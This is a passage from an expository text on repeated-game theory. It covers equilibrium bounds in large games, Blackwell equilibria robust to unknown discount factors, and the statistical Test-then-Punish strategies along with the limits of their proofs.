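At δ = 0.9 with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, the bound is about 0.09, so no player ever passes up a larger gain. Pai and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, not only every PPE, play in each period must be an approximate equilibrium of the one-shot game, or an approximate correlated equilibrium when signals are private. In many large games ε and γ approach zero as the number of players grows, so at a fixed δ repetition adds almost nothing to what players can sustain in the one-shot game. This is consistent with the folk theorem, which fixes the number of players and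 then raises δ toward 1, making the bound arbitrarily large.

### When nobody knows the exact discount factor

An analyst who knows that players are patient rarely knows δ exactly, and the players may not know each other's discount factors. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore study Blackwell equilibria, which are strategies that remain an equilibrium whenever every player's discount factor is above some threshold, even if those factors differ.

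Randomised actions are the main obstacle. Suppose a player randomises between two actions. Let d₀ be the difference between their payoffs today, and d₁, d₂ and so on the differences in expected payoffs in later periods. She is indifferent only if

d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + … = 0.

If this holds for every δ in an interval, every term must be zero. The two actions must then give her the same payoff today and in each later period, so a future reward can't compensate her for choosing an action with a lower payoff today.

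When players observe each other's actions, this affects only punishments that require randomising. The punishers must get the same current-period payoff from each action they use, which can raise the lowest payoff they can impose. In one example, a player's usual minmax payoff is 1/2, the lowest payoff under this constraint is 3/4, and punishment by pure actions gives 1. A folk theorem still holds for payoffs above the new minimums if the set of those payoffs has full dimension.

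With noisy public signals, even two actions that pay the same today usually lead to different signal probabilities, and so to different payoffs later. This explains the earlier result that, without a public random draw, generically only pure profiles and one-shot equilibria survive. Players can still sustain a large set of payoffs this way if two conditions hold:

- Every pure profile has pairwise full rank.
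- For some pure profile, there is a set of signals that becomes less likely whenever any one player deviates.

Sufficiently patient players can then sustain every payoff vector in the interior of the set of feasible vectors that give each player at least a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lower of the player's pure-action minmax payoff and worst one-shot equilibrium payoff. The second condition is a technical one that lets the players imitate a public random draw.

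The proof makes strategies robust by restarting them at random. Suppose a strategy profile is an equilibrium for every δ between 0.75 and 0.85. If the players discard the history and start again with probability 0.2 after each period, their incentives at discount factor δ are the same as under the original profile at 0.8δ. For every δ from 0.94 up to 1, 0.8δ is between 0.75 and 0.85, so the new strategies are a Blackwell equilibrium.

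Some of the higher payoffs found earlier are lost if the same strategies have to work at more than one value of δ. In the partnership variant with good-signal probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the gain from randomised public strategies depends on rewards that match δ exactly. The private strategies for that game have the same weakness, since any given switching probabilities make players indifferent at only one δ.

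A Blackwell equilibrium also guarantees only that the incentives hold at every sufficiently high δ, and its payoff can still change with δ. Ordinary grim trigger, for example, is a Blackwell equilibrium whose payoff falls toward zero as δ approaches 1.

### Testing before punishing

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach. The players agree on the probabilities with which each will choose actions, and use a statistical test to check whether everyone's observed actions fit those probabilities. If someone fails the test, all players switch permanently to a one-shot Nash equilibrium.

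One version tests continuously. In every period, the other players use past frequencies to estimate how likely each player was to choose the observed action, then divide that estimate by the agreed probability. They multiply these ratios over time and start a punishment if a player's product reaches N/γ, where N is the number of players. If a player complies, the expected value of the product never exceeds 1, so the probability that anyone ever triggers a false punishment is at most γ. But the test is guaranteed to detect only deviations to some other fixed set of probabilities, and the strategies form only an approximate Nash equilibrium. After a long record of compliance, a player could deviate for a long time before the test detected it.

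The other version divides the game into blocks and tests only the actions in the latest block, so nobody can build up a good record to exploit. It deters all kinds of deviation but satisfies a weaker condition than subgame perfection. At each date, with probability close to 1, play must have reached a history after which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Players may gain a lot by deviating after the remaining, unlikely histories, which PPE does not allow.

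Under mild conditions, a false punishment is also certain to happen eventually in the block version. The payoffs stay close to the target only because it usually comes late relative to the players' patience, so the blocks must become longer as δ rises. With two players, two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the formula used in the proof gives blocks of about 1.1 million periods, and 1 − δ must be between about 3 and 6 billionths. These values are sufficient for the proof, but shorter blocks might work in practice.

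Capitaine and colleagues prove their result only for payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently and that give everyone at least the chosen Nash payoff. They describe it more broadly, as covering every feasible and individually rational payoff under imperfect monitoring. The theorems also assume that players see each other's actions exactly and that only the probabilities behind those actions are hidden. In the paper's motivating examples, financial auditing and anti-doping tests, the conduct itself is hidden. A test for deviations would then have to use noisy evidence of actions, and whether it could tell one player's deviation from another's would again depend on the signals.
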